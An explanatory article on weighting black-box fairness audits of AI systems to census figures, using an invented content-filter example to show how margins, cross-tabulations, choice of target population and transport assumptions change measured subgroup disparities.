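# Weighting a fairness audit to census figures: when it measures subgroup disparities correctly

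## What the auditor has and what is missing

A fairness audit checks whether an AI system treats groups of people differently, most often by comparing how often the system makes mistakes about each group. Some auditors work with the company that runs the system and can use its records. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a university team, can often only send inputs to the system and record the outputs. Researchers call this black-box access, and it is enough for a good deal of work. In *Lost in Moderation*, for example, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial content filters, which platforms use to find abusive posts.

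Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one such filter wrongly flags posts by Black authors more often than posts by White authors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that in 2019 Sap and colleagues trained models on widely used hate-speech datasets and found them up to two times more likely to label tweets offensive when the tweets were in African American English or came from self-identified African Americans. The auditor has 1,000 posts, one each from 500 Black and 500 White authors. Human readers have marked every post as toxic or harmless, and the authors have stated their race and age. Running the posts through the filter takes about 17 minutes at one query per second, the slowest rate limit among the services that Hartmann and colleagues tested.

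The auditor has no description of the people who use the platform. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) point out in *P2NIA* that platforms keep this hidden for reasons of privacy or trade secrecy, and they tried to find out how much error that causes. They took a model trained on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and measured how much more often it gave a positive prediction to one sex than to the other. Among Californians the difference was 0.01, or one percentage point. Then they repeated the measurement with people from each of the other states in the dataset, as an auditor without Californian data would have to. The results were off by about 0.13 on average. The model was the same throughout, so the error came entirely from who was in the sample.

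### Samples, populations and published tables

The 1,000 posts are the *source sample*, meaning the labelled people, texts or images on which the auditor runs the system. The *target population* is the people the audit makes its claim about, for now the adults of a country with a good census. The *protected attribute*, usually written A, is the characteristic whose groups the audit compares. Here it is race, with A = 1 for Black authors and A = 0 for White authors. (A real census has more groups, but two keep the arithmetic short.) An *adjustment variable*, written X, is another recorded characteristic that the auditor uses in the weighting because error rates vary with it. Here it is age, but there can be several. A *cell* is one combination of the protected attribute and the adjustment variables, such as Black authors under 35. Two races and two age bands make four cells.

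Census offices publish population figures in two forms, and nearly everything later turns on the difference between them. A *margin* is the distribution of one variable alone. Suppose the census reports that 20% of adults are Black and 80% White, and, in a separate table, that 32% of adults are under 35. Those are two margins. A *cross-tabulation* gives the variables together:

| Share of all adults | Under 35 | 35 and over | Total |
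|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| White | 24% | 56% | 80% |
| Total | 32% | 68% | 100% |

Anyone with the four inner numbers can add them to get both margins, but the margins alone are not enough to recover the inner numbers. For example, a country where every Black adult and 15% of White adults are under 35 would have the same totals.

In practice, auditors encounter both cross-tabulations and margins. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the face-matching software in Britain's Police National Database, weights its results to two sets of official figures. The arrest figures it cites are cross-tabulated by ethnicity and sex, with separate counts for Asian women, Asian men, and so on. The census figures it cites are a margin that covers only ethnicity (81.7% White, 9.3% Asian, 4.0% Black). The paper on the survey-weighting software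 package *balance* (2023) says that analysts commonly have the margins and often lack the joint distribution.

### What the audit compares

Here is what the filter did with the 1,000 posts, in invented numbers.

| | Black authors | White authors | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 400 | 400 | | |
| Harmless posts flagged | 60 | 30 | | |
| Toxic posts | 100 | 100 | | |
| Toxic posts missed | 20 | 25 | | |
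| Selection rate | 28% | 21% | +7 points | 1.33 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 7.5% | +7.5 points | 2.00 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 25% | −5 points | 0.80 |

The *selection rate* is the share of all posts that the system flags, whether or not they are toxic. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless posts that it flags. The *false negative rate* is the share of toxic posts that it lets through. Hartmann and colleagues call an excess of false positives over-moderation and an excess of false negatives under-moderation, and their results show why an auditor should report both. On one dataset of subtle, partly synthetic hate speech, Google's Perspective filter wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

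Which error matters also depends on whether the groups are the people who wrote the text or the people it is about. Their groups are the people a text is *about*, so a missed insult harms a member of the group. In this example the groups are the people who *wrote* the posts, and a false positive harms the author, so the rest of the example uses the false positive rate.

Unlike the error rates, the selection rate depends on how common toxic posts are. In the table, one post in five is toxic. If only one in fifty were toxic in both groups, the filter's error rates could stay the same and the selection rates would still fall to 16.3% and 8.9%, raising their ratio from 1.33 to 1.84. Weighting to race and age would not correct for this, because no census table records how many toxic posts people write.

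Research papers give formal names to gaps in these rates. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues define three, each as an absolute difference between two groups:

- *Demographic parity* compares selection rates. In the table the gap is 0.07.
- *Equality of opportunity* compares true positive rates, the share of toxic posts caught. Since every toxic post is either caught or missed, this equals the gap in false negative rates, 0.05.
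- *Equalized odds* takes whichever is larger, the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates: 0.075.

Taking absolute values hides the direction, and in the table the directions disagree, so the sign is worth reporting as well.

Regulators sometimes prefer the ratio. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an "impact ratio" as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In its worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's ratio is 0.979. Being selected for an interview benefits a candidate, so a low ratio signals disadvantage. With a content filter, the most selected group is the worst off, so an auditor who uses the same formula has to read a low ratio as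 a sign of advantage.

Differences and ratios between selection rates are not interchangeable. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues judge their error of 0.13 against a tolerance of 0.2, which they derive from the 80% rule, a US rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest. But a ratio of 80% corresponds to a 20-point difference only when the highest rate is 100%. If the highest rate is 50%, the rule allows a difference of 10 points, which is smaller than their 13-point error. Their finding is therefore, if anything, worse for the unassisted auditor than they suggest.

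For all these measures, L equals 1 when the error or outcome the auditor is counting happens and 0 when it does not. For the false positive rate, for example, the auditor looks only at harmless posts and sets L = 1 for each one that the filter flags.

### What a weight does

A *weight* is a number that determines how much an item in the source sample counts. Suppose the 800 harmless posts break down by age as follows and, for simplicity, that every adult in the target population writes one harmless post. The target shares come from the cross-tabulation above, where 8 of every 20 Black adults (40%) are under 35.

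| Cell | Flagged | False positive rate | Share of group, sample | Share of group, target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, under 35 | 54 of 300 | 18% | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |
| Black, 35 and over | 6 of 100 | 6% | 25% | 60% | 2.40 |
| White, under 35 | 24 of 200 | 12% | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| White, 35 and over | 6 of 200 | 3% | 50% | 70% | 1.40 |

Each weight is the target share divided by the sample share. The sample has too many young Black authors, so each of their posts counts as about half a post, and each post by an older Black author counts as 2.4 posts. After weighting, the false positive rate is 10.8% for Black authors and 5.7% for White authors. The difference falls from 7.5 points to 5.1 because part of the original difference arose from the disproportionate number of young people among the Black authors in the sample.

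The 5.1 points are the *crude gap*, the difference between the two groups' overall flag rates in the target population, whatever causes it. Some of it comes from age, since Black adults in this country are younger on average and the filter flags younger authors more. The *within-cell gap* compares authors in the same age group, and it is 6 points among the young and 3 among the older. An auditor can reasonably report either kind, but readers of a report that says only "the gap" have to guess which one it means.

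In symbols, write r(a, x) for the rate at which L = 1 in the cell with A = a and X = x, and q(x | a) for the share of group a in the target population that has X = x. The overall rate of group a is then

R(a) = Σₓ q(x | a) · r(a, x)

and the crude gap is R(1) − R(0). The within-cell gap at x is r(1, x) − r(0, x). The auditor estimates r from the source sample, on the assumption that each cell's error rate is the same in the target population (the *transport condition*). The other factor, q, has to come from somewhere else. It is the age mix *inside* each racial group, which the cross-tabulation contains and the separate margins do not.

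Weights can change a result substantially. The National Physical Laboratory recruited 401 people, many through acting agencies, in roughly balanced numbers by sex and ethnicity, and searched for their faces in a database of about 180,000 police images. At a permissive matching threshold, a search for somebody who was not in the database returned at least one wrong candidate 34% of the time when every combination of ethnicity and sex counted equally, 15% when weighted to the census and 13% when weighted to arrests. Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates under equal weights, 15% under census weights and 9% under arrest weights. The weights changed only how much each combination of ethnicity and sex contributed to the totals, not the face comparisons or the error rates within each combination. At a stricter threshold, for example, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black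 women and 0.4% for Black men, whichever weights were used.

### Where the idea comes from

Weighting to known totals is older than AI. In *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* (1970), Fienberg credited W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan with first proposing, in 1940, the procedure for estimating the cells of a table when its marginal totals are known. They were working on the 1940 US census, which asked everyone some questions but could afford to produce many of the cross-tabulations only for a sample. They adjusted the sample's table until its totals matched the full count. Survey statisticians now call this procedure raking.

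In 1992 Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal put raking and related methods into one framework, called calibration. As *A note on joint calibration estimators for totals and quantiles* (2023) explains, the statistician looks for new weights that reproduce the known population totals exactly while staying as close as possible to the original ones. In a probability survey, a respondent's original weight is one divided by the probability of selecting that person. An auditor who collected posts wherever they were available doesn't know these probabilities and will usually start from equal weights. Deming and Stephan's sample also came from the population whose totals they were matching, but nobody can say that about the auditor's sample.

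Pollsters who rely on online volunteers face a similar limitation and still weight their responses. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) explains how they match respondents to census totals. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) considers a medical study with a full record for each patient but only summary figures for the target population, because privacy rules block the rest. The content-filter audit has the same kind of data, with posts in place of patients.

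Auditors of AI systems like the method partly because it requires nothing from the platform. The census is free, official and hard for the audited company to dismiss as the auditor's invention. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) stresses that statisticians compute calibration weights without using the outcomes. An auditor could therefore publish the weights before sending the first query, so nobody could accuse the auditor of choosing them to fit a conclusion. The method might also fill a gap in some regulation. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lets an audit use test data when there are too few records of a tool's real use, and asks for a description of where the data came from, but its provision on test data has no rule for making them resemble the real applicants.

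An auditor who has only separate margins can still compute weights and use the weighted sample to estimate a gap between the groups. That estimate might establish the crude gap in the target population, the within-cell gap, or either one under conditions that the auditor can check. It might also establish neither unless the auditor has a table that nobody has published.

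## Deciding whose disparity is being measured

Before running any posts through the filter, the auditor should write down which population the result will describe and which measure it will use. For the content filter, a full statement might be: "among harmless posts by adults living in the country in 2026, the flag rate for Black authors minus the flag rate for White authors, counting each adult once". Changing any part of that statement can change the answer. A report that mentions only "the gap, weighted to the census" omits most of these details, and in one common case the weighting has no effect on the gap.

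### Weighting to race shares alone

The simplest way to use the census is to match the race shares and nothing else. All posts by Black authors then get one weight, c₁, and all posts by White authors get another, c₀. The weighted flag rate of group a is

Σᵢ cₐLᵢ / Σᵢ cₐ = cₐ Σᵢ Lᵢ / (cₐ nₐ) = Σᵢ Lᵢ / nₐ

where the sums run over the nₐ harmless posts by that group's authors. The weight multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels and leaves the plain unweighted rate. The same happens in the other group, so the difference between the two rates stays where it was, and so does their ratio. Only the overall flag rate can change, because it averages the group rates in proportion to the groups' shares.

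Black authors wrote half of the 800 harmless posts in the sample, but their census share is 20%. Their weight is therefore 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the weight for White authors is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The 60 wrongly flagged posts by Black authors now count as 24 out of 160, which is still 15%. The 30 by White authors count as 48 out of 640, which is still 7.5%. The overall rate falls from 11.25% to 9%, but the gap stays at 7.5 points. Knowing that an audit was weighted to census race shares therefore helps readers interpret its overall error rate, but not the gap between groups.

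Some audits compare each group with the overall average instead of with another group, and weighting changes the gaps they report. The filter's rate for Black authors is 15% with or without weighting, but its gap above the average grows from 3.75 points to 6 because weighting moves the average towards the White rate.

The cancellation also occurs when the weights depend on more than one variable. Weights that depend only on race and sex do not change the rate for Black women, which is why the National Physical Laboratory's figure for Black women was the same under all its weightings. Such weights can still change the gap between Black and White people as a whole, because they change the balance of women and men within each group. A weighted gap can differ from an unweighted one only when the weights have changed the composition of at least one group, and an auditor who reports such a difference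 should be able to say what changed.

### The crude gap and the within-cell gap

In the running example it was age, and the result was a crude gap of 5.1 points. The crude gap answers a question about burden: how much more often does the filter wrongly flag Black adults than White adults? The within-cell gap answers a question about like cases: how much more often does it wrongly flag a Black author than a White author of the same age? One equation connects them:

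R(1) − R(0) = Σₓ q(x | 1)·[r(1, x) − r(0, x)] + Σₓ [q(x | 1) − q(x | 0)]·r(0, x)

The first sum averages the within-cell gaps, weighted by the age distribution of Black adults, which gives 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2 points. The second is the gap that would remain if the filter flagged Black authors at the same rates as White authors of the same age. This gap is 0.9 points and exists only because Black adults in this country are younger. Demographers have split differences between rates in this way since the 1950s.

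The split depends on whose ages the auditor averages over. With the ages of White adults, the two parts are 3.9 and 1.2. With the ages of all adults, 32% of whom are under 35, the average within-cell gap is 4.0. To calculate this average, the auditor needs only a census table of ages for all adults, but the crude gap requires a table of ages within each racial group.

The two kinds of gap can have opposite signs. Suppose 20% of a platform's Black users and 80% of its White users are under 35, each cell's rate is the same as before, and each user writes one harmless post. The filter then wrongly flags 8.4% of the Black users' posts and 10.2% of the White users'. The crude gap is −1.8 points, although the filter wrongly flags Black authors' posts at a higher rate in both age bands, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A company could truthfully report that its Black users suffer fewer wrongful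 flags, even though they fare worse than White users of the same age.

Whether the within-cell gap is the real disparity, with only demographic noise removed, depends on what the auditor has adjusted for. Suppose the auditor adjusted for dialect, and the filter flagged African American English twice as often as other English no matter who wrote it. Comparing Black and White writers who use the same dialect would then show no gap, because the adjustment would have removed the effect of dialect, which causes the harm. Adjusting for age is easier to defend, but if the filter flags young people's slang too readily, it hides the fact that a younger group is wrongly flagged more often.

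The crude gap also has a weakness, because a perfectly good system can produce one. Suppose posts with swearing are toxic 60% of the time and posts without it 10% of the time, whoever wrote them, and the filter has no other information. Flagging all posts with swearing and no others then makes the fewest mistakes for any group. Suppose also that one group swears in 50% of its posts and the other in 20%. Out of 100 posts by the first group, 20 are harmless with swearing and 45 are harmless without, so the false positive rate is 20/65, or 31%. For the second group it is 8/80, or 10%. The false negative rate is 14% for the first group and 40% for the second.

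Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) give the general version of this argument in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. (A disaggregated evaluation reports performance group by group.) They drew causal diagrams for six ways in which groups can differ, and in none of them did the best possible prediction guarantee equal performance. The swearing example is what they call covariate shift, where the groups differ in the inputs, here how often they swear, but the relation between input and outcome is the same for both. Comparing people who swear equally often then removes the gap between the groups. That comparison generally would not remove the gap if swearing signalled toxicity in one group and friendliness in the other.

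Their remedy is to report a weighted comparison alongside the ordinary one. The auditor takes the results for the whole population, weights them to match one group's mix of X, and subtracts the weighted average from the group's own rate. In the filter example, using the census cross-tabulation, the Black rate of 10.8% is 4.1 points above the 6.7% rate for all adults. If all adults had the same age distribution as Black adults, their rate would be 7.5%. Age therefore accounts for 0.8 of the 4.1 points, leaving 3.3.

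Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census microdata, with racial and ethnic groups. The recorded characteristics explained a good part of the differences in performance when the models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, but generally did not when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance. The researchers acknowledge that, under covariate shift, an arbitrarily bad model can pass the test if it ignores group membership. For example, a filter that was equally bad on young people's posts for both races would have no within-cell gap. The researchers also assume that fairness requires predicting the recorded label accurately, which an auditor who distrusts the human readers' labels can't assume.

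It is sensible to report both the crude gap and the within-cell gap, and to list the adjustment variables beside the within-cell gap. If only one can be the headline figure, the crude gap suits a complaint about who gets hurt, and the within-cell gap an inquiry into what to repair.

### Residents, users and the people subject to the decision

So far the target population has been every adult resident, because a census describes residents. That suits a question about the public at large, such as whether a government should adopt the filter for a service everybody has to use. For a complaint about one platform, the target population should be the people on that platform. For a hiring tool, it should be the applicants the tool can harm rather than the employers who use it.

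Two Pew Research Center surveys show how far users differ from residents. *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) draws on a survey of 5,511 US adults between January and June. For chatbots, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults in February. The table gives the share of each group who said they use the service.

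| US adults, 2026 | Any AI chatbot | TikTok | Snapchat | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 65% | 56% | 31% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 11% | 4% | 7% |
| White | 46% | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| Black | 49% | 51% | 32% | 25% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 53% | 30% | 20% |
| Asian (English speakers, for chatbots) | 70% | 37% | 23% | 27% |
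| Men | 50% | 31% | 21% | 23% |
| Women | 47% | 43% | 30% | 14% |

An auditor has to convert these rates of use to learn who the users are. Black adults are 1.7 times as likely as White adults to use TikTok (51% against 30%), so the ratio of Black to White people among its adult users is 1.7 times the ratio in the census. Likewise, the ratio of under-30s to over-65s is about 6 times the census ratio on TikTok and 14 times on Snapchat, so census weights would give over-65s far too much weight in an audit of Snapchat.

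A mismatch between the census and a product's users is easier to miss with chatbots. Adults under 30 are almost three times as likely to use them as people over 65, so the census gets the users' age mix wrong. An auditor who checked only race would still conclude that the census describes the users quite well, because Black and White adults use chatbots at nearly the same rate. The age mix affects the gap between Black and White users, but the race shares do not.

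Even a correct description of the users goes out of date. Pew Research Center's yearly figures show that 58% of adults under 30 and 10% of those 65 and over used ChatGPT in 2025, and 61% and 19% a year later. The younger group went from about six times as likely as the older group to use it to about three times, though Pew also changed the wording of its question. A definition of "current users" therefore needs a date. It also needs a lower age limit, because a survey of adults leaves out all children, and Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used one.

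Some people also use a service much more than others. Men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 27% of men and 20% of women use them every day. If the harm occurs each time somebody uses the system, the auditor has to count uses rather than users, and men's uses will probably outnumber women's.

This changes the result for the content filter. Suppose 60% of under-35s and 20% of older adults use the platform, regardless of race, and each younger user writes four times as many harmless posts as each older user. The rates in each cell are the same as before.

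| What the audit counts | Black | White | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adult in the country once | 10.8% | 5.7% | 5.1 points | 1.9 |
| Each platform user once | 14.0% | 8.1% | 5.9 points | 1.7 |
| Each harmless post on the platform once | 16.7% | 10.5% | 6.1 points | 1.6 |

Weighting the audit to posts instead of residents increases the difference between subgroups but reduces the ratio. A critic who reports differences could therefore say that the census figures understate the disparity, while the company could report ratios and say that they overstate it. Both would be right, which is a good reason to choose the population and the measure together, before anyone knows the results.

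The calculation also assumes that Black and White adults of the same age are equally likely to join. TikTok's usage rates of 51% and 30% make that doubtful, and the auditor can't check it with published surveys. Pew Research Center's fact sheet gives social media use by age in one table and by race in another, but not by age within race, so the auditor again has only margins.

The last row is probably the best target for the filter, since the filter decides post by post. But an auditor who cannot describe the platform's posts may do better to make an honest claim about residents than a speculative one about users. Residents are also the better target if the filter affects who stays on the platform. If wrongful flags have driven Black authors away, those who remain may be the ones the filter flags least, and an audit of current users will miss the people who left.

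### Two companies, two populations, two winners

Drug companies face a commercial version of this problem. When nobody has tested two new drugs against each other, a company may compare the results of its own trial with the published results of a competitor's. It has full records only for its own patients, so it weights them to match the competitor's published summary. *Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons* (Fang and He, 2025) discusses a hypothetical case, first published earlier that year, in which two companies follow this procedure correctly and each finds that its own drug is better.

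Each company has compared its drug with a placebo in a trial of 1,200 people. The survival rates are:

| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 | Placebo (both trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Other patients | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Black patients make up one third of Company 1's trial and two thirds of Company 2's. To match Company 2's trial, Company 1 weights its Black patients up to two thirds of the total. Survival on Drug 1 becomes ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 20% = 66.7%, compared with 30% on placebo. In Company 2's trial, survival was 56.7% on Drug 2 and also 30% on placebo.

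Such results are usually expressed as log odds ratios. The odds are the number of survivors per death, and the log odds ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the drug's odds to the placebo's. It is 1.540 for Drug 1 and 1.115 for Drug 2, a difference of 0.425 in favour of Drug 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.802.

Company 2 weights its own patients to match Company 1's trial, where one third are Black. After weighting, 43.3% survive on Drug 1 and 53.3% on Drug 2, a difference in log odds of −0.402, with an interval from −0.790 to −0.014. Both companies' results are statistically significant. Before any weighting, the two drugs had nearly the same score in their own trials, about 1.12.

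Both companies are correct, but each has compared the drugs for its competitor's patients. Drug 1 saves 30 more Black patients in every hundred than Drug 2, and 30 fewer in every hundred other patients. If a share p of the patients is Black, Drug 1's advantage is 60p − 30 percentage points, so Drug 1 saves more patients overall when p is above one half and Drug 2 saves more when p is below it.

Fang and He propose that a third party, such as the agency that decides which drugs to pay for, should make both companies weight to the same population. They suggest the overlap between the two trials, which is half Black and in which the drugs tie. That ends the dispute, but it's hard to see why the agency should care about that population. An agency wants to know about the patients who will take the drug, and nothing in the example suggests that half of them are Black. It would do better to name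 its own patients as the target, provided the trials included people like them.

In an audit, the two racial groups correspond to the drugs, and age corresponds to the patients' race. If the filter is harder on young Black authors and on older White authors, a company and its critics can each pick an age mix that gives the gap the sign they want. The auditor can check for this problem without population figures by seeing whether the within-cell gaps all have the same sign. In the running example they are 6 and 3 points, so changing the age mix applied to both groups can only move the overall gap between 3 and 6 points. The crude gap can still have the opposite sign because it uses a separate age mix for each group, which is how it came to −1.8 points on the imaginary platform above.

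### Which population figures US courts have accepted

American judges have been arguing about the right comparison population since the 1970s, mostly in employment cases. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. The Supreme Court relied partly on the 1960 census, in which 34% of White men in the state and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. The Court accepted national figures indicating that the two requirements together would rule out about 41% of women and under 1% of men.

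Alabama objected that the figures did not describe the actual applicants. The Court answered that applicants might be the wrong group, since a woman who knew she was too short might never have applied. It also saw no reason to think that people in Alabama differed much in height and weight from people in the rest of the country. This is an early, informal version of the question of whether rates measured in one population hold in another.

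On the same day, the Court insisted on a narrower population in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. The case was about whether a suburban district near St. Louis discriminated against Black teachers. The trial judge had compared the district's teachers with its pupils, very few of whom were Black. The Supreme Court said that the proper comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market, because general population figures may prove little when a job needs special qualifications. The result depended on whether that market included the city of St. Louis. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the area with the city and 5.7% without it. Over two school years the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. With the city included, the expected number of Black teachers was about 62, and the shortfall is about 6.5 standard deviations, far too large to put down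 to chance. Without the city, the expected number was about 23, and the shortfall is about 1.7 standard deviations, which chance could well explain. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which area to use.

The decisions can be reconciled by looking at whether the job requirement was in dispute. In *Griggs* and *Dothard* the plaintiffs challenged the requirement, so limiting the population to people who met it would have assumed that it was justified. In *Hazelwood* nobody disputed that teachers need a teaching qualification. An auditor of a hiring tool can reason the same way. Licensed nurses are the right population for a tool that ranks nurses, but if the tool applies a requirement that the job may not need, the population should include the people that requirement excludes.

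The figures in *Griggs* and *Dothard* were also cross-tabulations, with diplomas broken down by race and heights and weights by sex. Separate totals for race and for diplomas could not have shown which group the diploma rule excluded more often.

*Griggs* and *Dothard* were disparate-impact cases. Under that doctrine, an employer could be liable for a rule that disproportionately excluded one group, even without intending to discriminate, unless the job justified the rule. *Hazelwood* concerned deliberate discrimination. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the disparate-impact doctrine to *Griggs*. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* explains that in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

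Federal agencies are now abandoning disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 told them to give such cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has been closing complaints. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a suit by a former Amazon driver whose complaint about delivery quotas and bathroom breaks the commission dismissed. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Several departments have also repealed their own rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money. Ogletree Deakins lists Justice, Interior, Transportation and Agriculture, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) adds Education.

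Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, points out that the opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and that private plaintiffs can still sue. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) adds that liability under state and local laws remains. If an audit of a hiring tool finds a large gap, it is unlikely to start a federal investigation at present, but it could still matter in a private lawsuit or to a state or city regulator. The employer's lawyers would then probably ask, as Alabama's did, why the auditor did not compare the people who applied.

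## The conditions under which weighting gives the right answer

When the Supreme Court applied national height and weight figures to Alabama, it assumed that people in Alabama were built much like people elsewhere. An auditor who applies error rates from 1,000 collected posts to a whole country similarly assumes that those posts are much like the country's other posts. Deriving the weighted rate step by step shows what the auditor must assume.

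### Where each assumption enters

Write Pₛ for proportions in the source sample and Pₜ for proportions in the target population. Whatever the source sample looks like, the rate at which the error happens to group a in the target population is

Pₜ(L = 1 | A = a) = Σₓ Pₜ(X = x | A = a) · Pₜ(L = 1 | A = a, X = x)

The auditor has no labelled posts from the target population, so the last factor is unknown. Substituting the source sample's rate for the same cell gives the earlier formula for R(a):

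Pₜ(L = 1 | A = a) = Σₓ Pₜ(X = x | A = a) · Pₛ(L = 1 | A = a, X = x)

The substitution is correct if the transport condition holds and there is *overlap*, meaning that every cell in the target population also appears in the source sample, since a cell with no posts has no rate. One factor comes from a census office and the other from the auditor's own data, so "Black" and "under 35" must mean the same thing in both. L measures what one system did, so the system the auditor queries must be the one the target population encounters.

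In *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) prove a result of this form for any measure that averages a model's errors over people, assuming versions of the transport condition and overlap. Their transport condition is more plausible than the auditor's because their X includes every input the model uses, so people with the same X get the same prediction and only their true outcomes can differ. The auditor's X is age, so the text of the post can also differ among people with the same X.

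### The posts inside each cell

A filter that nobody changes treats the same text the same way wherever the text comes from. Let f(w) be the probability that it flags the text w. The false positive rate in one cell is then

r(a, x) = Σ P(text = w | A = a, X = x, harmless) · f(w)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Since f is the same in the source and the target, the rate can differ only if the mix of harmless texts differs. For a measure that counts false positives and false negatives together, the mix of true labels matters as well, because flagging a given text is a mistake only if the text is harmless.

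People of the same race and age can therefore have different error rates in two samples. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 28% of young Black authors' harmless posts in African American English and 8% of their other harmless posts. If half of the sample's posts in that cell are in the dialect, the cell's rate is 18%, as in the running example. If only a fifth of such posts nationwide are in the dialect, the true rate is 12%. The weighted rate for Black authors should then be 8.4% instead of 10.8%, and the gap 2.7 points instead of 5.1. Census weights cannot correct this error because they change how much each cell counts, not the mix of posts within it.

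Topic and style have the same effect. Posts from an election month may contain more harmless anger than posts from a quiet one. An auditor of a chatbot may send complete, correctly spelled questions while many users type fragments. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) deals with this when estimating how people would rate a chatbot's answers. Its adjustment variables describe the rater, but also the prompt and the answer, which census tables don't cover. The method still relies on the assumption that these descriptions are rich enough.

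Lighting in face photographs varies even between pictures of the same person. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, used police mugshots of Black and White women, taken under nominally controlled lighting. They ran a face matcher on pairs of photographs of the same woman and measured the distance between the two groups' similarity scores. White women had lower scores, which makes a missed match more likely. When the researchers kept only the 1,000 pairs per group whose two photographs were closest in brightness, the distance between the groups shrank by 46.8%. Selecting pairs by how brightness was spread across the face reduced it by up to 57.6%, but selecting pairs in which both faces had a single dominant brightness level increased it by 15.6%. The matcher and the demographic groups were the same throughout. An auditor who uses studio photographs could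 therefore get the wrong gap for a system that uses street cameras, even with perfect weights for age, sex and race.

An item's chance of entering the sample can also depend on whether it was misclassified. Suppose the posts come from a forum where people complain about wrongful removals, so a wrongly flagged post is twice as likely to enter the sample as any other harmless post. In every age band, an actual false positive rate of 10% will then look like about 18%. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when selection has distorted the data, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how items were selected.

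### Overlap and identical measurement

Overlap requires every cell in the target population to appear in the source sample. If the country has Black authors over 65 and the sample has none, their weight would be a positive share divided by zero, which is undefined. The sample may still contain cells that the target population lacks, since those get a weight of zero.

The auditor can hide this problem by using broader cells. In the running example, the band "35 and over" could satisfy overlap even if the source included no one over 65. The 6% false positive rate for older Black authors would then describe only people between 35 and 65, and the auditor would be assuming that it holds for everyone older. Broader cells therefore make the transport condition harder to believe. Cells that are very rare in the source are also a problem, because a few posts then get enormous weights. Ulichney and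 Coston (2026) rule this out in *Beyond the Training Distribution* by assuming a limit on how much more common any kind of record can be in the target than in the source.

The audit and the census don't measure age identically if, for example, the auditor guesses ages from profile pictures while the census asks people. Suppose a third of the Black authors whom the auditor puts in the younger cell are really 35 or over. The cell's measured rate falls from 18% to 14%, and the weighted rate for Black authors from 10.8% to 9.2%, although the filter and the posts are the same. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* reports Pajouheshnia and colleagues' argument that such differences can make a medical prediction model perform worse in a new population even if the populations are otherwise alike. The remedy in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate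 predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* is to state whether both settings use the same measurement procedure and, where they don't, to model the relation between the two measurements.

The true label needs the same care, because "harmless" means harmless according to the auditor's human readers. A platform with a stricter rule would count fewer of the flags as mistakes.

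### The system behind the interface

Auditors usually query a system through an API, an interface for computer programs, while most people use an app or a website. To test whether this matters, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as that between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. The tests with significant differences included one of social bias.

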